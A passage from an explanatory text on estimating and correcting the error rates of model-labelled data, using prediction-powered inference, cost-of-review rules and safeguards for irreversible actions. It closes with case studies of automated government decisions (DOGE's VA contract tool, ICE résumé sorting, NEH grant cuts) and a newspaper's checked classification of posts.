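Suppose the shop wants to know what share of messages is about billing. The model labels 26% of 10,000 messages as billing. Clerks label another 500, chosen at random, and mark 120 (24%) as billing. On those 500, the model wrongly adds 20 messages to billing and misses 5, so it labels 135 (27%) as billing. Its average error is 15/500, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 26% − 3% = 23%. The variance of the error, f − Y, is 25/500 − 0.03² = 0.0491, and the variance of the model's labels,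 f, is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 26.0% | 25.1–26.9% |
| Clerk labels alone | 24.0% | 20.3–27.7% |
| Both combined | 23.0% | 20.9–25.1% |

The model-only interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't account for the model using the label "billing" too often. The combined interval corrects for this error and is as narrow as one computed from about 1,550 clerk labels, three times as many as the clerks produced.

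The guarantee assumes that both sets come from the same source and that nobody used the 500 clerk labels to develop the model. If the clerks label only messages with low confidence scores, or if the 500 labeled messages come from last year, the correction will be wrong.

The same method can estimate a pipeline's error rate. Y is then 1 if an invoice is faulty, and f is 1 if a second model flags it. The hypothetical checker described earlier flags 70% of the 580 faulty invoices and 5% of the good ones. Its false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove, so the basic method is worse than ignoring the checker. The shop would need about 16% more human checks for the same precision.

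*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight, which is close to 0 when the model's labels predict the human ones poorly. With the best weight and a very large N, the number of human labels needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between f and Y. For the checker, ρ is about 0.54, so the shop would need 29% fewer human checks. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating these sample sizes in advance.

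*PPI++* says its intervals always improve on those from human labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this holds only for large samples, because the best weight must be estimated from the same scarce human labels. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for n = 20 human labels and 0.10 for 100. They also found that the common version's intervals tend to be too narrow. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) cites their work for the view that the gains are often small in practice, and recommends using the model's labels only on the kinds of input where they are good.

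The method doesn't help with very rare errors. If 0.1% of invoices are faulty, 500 human checks will probably find none. The estimated correlation and the weight are then both zero, and the formula gives an error rate of 0% with no margin of error, which is wrong. The rule of three gives a more realistic range of 0% to 0.6%.

### Comparing harm with the cost of review

A measured error rate doesn't by itself tell the shop whether to let the pipeline run. That depends on what an error costs. Let e be the error rate, L the average harm from an error, c the cost of reviewing one item, and m the share of errors that a reviewer would miss anyway. Running without review is cheaper when

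e × L × (1 − m) < c

This applies to the whole stream the comparison that sets review thresholds for single fields. The table assumes that reviewers miss 20% of errors.

| | Customer messages | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Items a day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 8% | 5.8% |
| Harm per error | $2 | $30 |
| Harm that review would prevent, per day | $1,280 | $13,920 |
| Cost of reviewing everything, per day | $5,000 | $15,000 |

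The model should handle the messages unattended, even though it gets more of them wrong, because a misfiled complaint only reaches the right team a little later. The choice is closer for invoices. If the 5.8% comes from a sample of 1,000, the true rate could be from 4.4% to 7.2%, and review could prevent from about $10,600 to $17,300 of harm a day. The shop can't tell from this sample which option is cheaper. It could check more invoices, but reviewing only the doubtful ones would probably save more than either option in the table.

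The rule depends on an accurate value of L, and companies can easily set L too low by leaving out harm to other people. When a refund goes missing, for example, the customer bears most of the loss.

### Actions that cannot be undone

An average error rate is a poor guide when a single error can do lasting damage, such as sending a large payment to a fraudster or deleting the only copy of a record. Suppose the shop makes 100 payments a day that are large enough for one wrong transfer to be a disaster. If the owner will accept at most one wrong transfer a year, the error rate can be no higher than 1 in 36,500. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take about 109,500 checked payments without an error, which is three years' worth. No test before launch can provide that evidence, but a person can confirm 100 payments a day in a few hours.

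The other remedy is to make the action reversible. If payments to a new account wait two days, an audit on the first day can still stop them. Code can mark records as deleted but keep them for a month. A limit on the number of payments per hour also keeps a changed template from causing hundreds of wrong transfers before anybody notices.

### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

In March 2025, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, built a tool to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and its results. A model extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then labeled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could do without them.

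Some of the errors came from the models. They valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. When a page showed several numbers, they sometimes took the wrong one. These were older OpenAI models, and newer ones would probably do better.

Most of the problems came from the task, however. In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica reported that the models saw only the first 10,000 characters of each document. The prompt told them to spare "direct patient care" without explaining what the department needs in order to provide it, so they flagged internet service for its offices. Some wrong values came from outdated versions of contracts, and the correct values were in a public database that code could have searched. The model also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, even though the extraction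 step had returned "not found" for every field.

Simple code would have caught the worst of this. One rule could have stopped the pipeline when hundreds of contracts had the same value, and another could have set aside any contract with no extracted fields.

The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, told ProPublica that no contract ended without human review and that staff later corrected the wrong values. The department said its own experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. It is hard to know how careful these reviews were. Staff described having only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters, but both accounts predate the tool. A press release quoted in a Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs document said that career experts could stop a cancellation, but it also predates the tool.

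ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had canceled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. It did not establish that the tool led to the cancellations. According to ProPublica, Democratic members of the Senate committee later counted 655 canceled contracts in total and said the department's lists contained significant errors.

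### Recruits sorted by résumé

In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to sort new recruits by their résumés. Recruits with police experience took four weeks of online training, and everyone else was supposed to attend an eight-week course in person. According to an NBC News report in the AI Incident Database, *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026), the tool flagged anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers.

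The account comes from two unnamed officials. The Department of Homeland Security confirmed a "technological snag" affecting about 200 hires. It said they went on to full training and that nobody did enforcement work without it. ICE found the mistake more than a month into the hiring surge and began reviewing résumés by hand.

The report never says that the tool was a language model, and it matched on a single word, as a crude keyword search does. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well models read résumés, but strong evidence of the risk of launching without an audit. An audit could have found an error this common with far fewer than 3,000 checks. If one in five flagged recruits had no police experience, a random sample of 30 flagged résumés would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them.

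### Humanities grants

Two DOGE employees used ChatGPT in March 2025 to choose which grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities to cancel. Schuessler (2026), in *DOGE’s AI tool leads to sweeping humanities cuts*, reports that they gave it short summaries from the internet instead of the project files. They asked it, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and told it to answer yes or no in under 120 characters.

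The cuts came to more than $100 million, about half the agency's yearly budget, according to Fortune (2026). They included a museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and ventilation system. A legal complaint quoted in Techdirt's *DOGE Bro’s Grant Review Process Was Literally Just Asking ChatGPT* says that the employee who wrote the prompt did nothing to check how ChatGPT interpreted "DEI". The prompt also put the explanation after the yes-or-no answer, so the explanation could not influence the answer.

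The question was a bad way to decide who should lose a grant, and a better model would not have fixed that. Almost any history project "relates at all" to some group of people, so many of the yeses may have been correct. Nobody seems to have published an error rate, and without a definition of DEI there is no right answer to measure against.

In May 2026, a federal judge declared the terminations unlawful, finding that DOGE staff had no authority to make the decisions and had based them on characteristics such as race and gender (ABC News, *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*, 2026). Both findings concern the people who made the cuts, and would apply equally if they had sorted the grants by hand.

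### A newspaper that published its check

Journalists have used the same kind of yes-or-no classification with much better checks. In *Using LLMs in Data Journalism Can Be Trustworthy*, a guide from the investigative reporters' organization IRE, a newspaper journalist describes an analysis of how often Elon Musk posts about race. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 65,918 posts, and its answers matched the journalist's on 93% of the 400 posts the journalist also classified by hand. The newspaper's article told readers what data and model it used, how it defined the category, how many posts it checked and how accurate the model was.

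The 93% accuracy, measured on 400 posts, has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. It implies around 4,600 wrong labels in the full set, which is tolerable for a claim about a broad pattern but not for an accusation about one post. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which way the errors go, and if few of the posts were about race, always answering "no" would score well too. The number of posts wrongly included and the number missed would have been more useful, and prediction-powered inference could have used the same 400 checks to produce a corrected total.

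The guide advises journalists to change the prompt or the model until the accuracy is good. If they keep testing on the same posts, the final accuracy figure will be somewhat too high, because they will have picked the prompt that happens to suit those posts. Using a fresh sample for the last test avoids this, but it means reading another few hundred posts.
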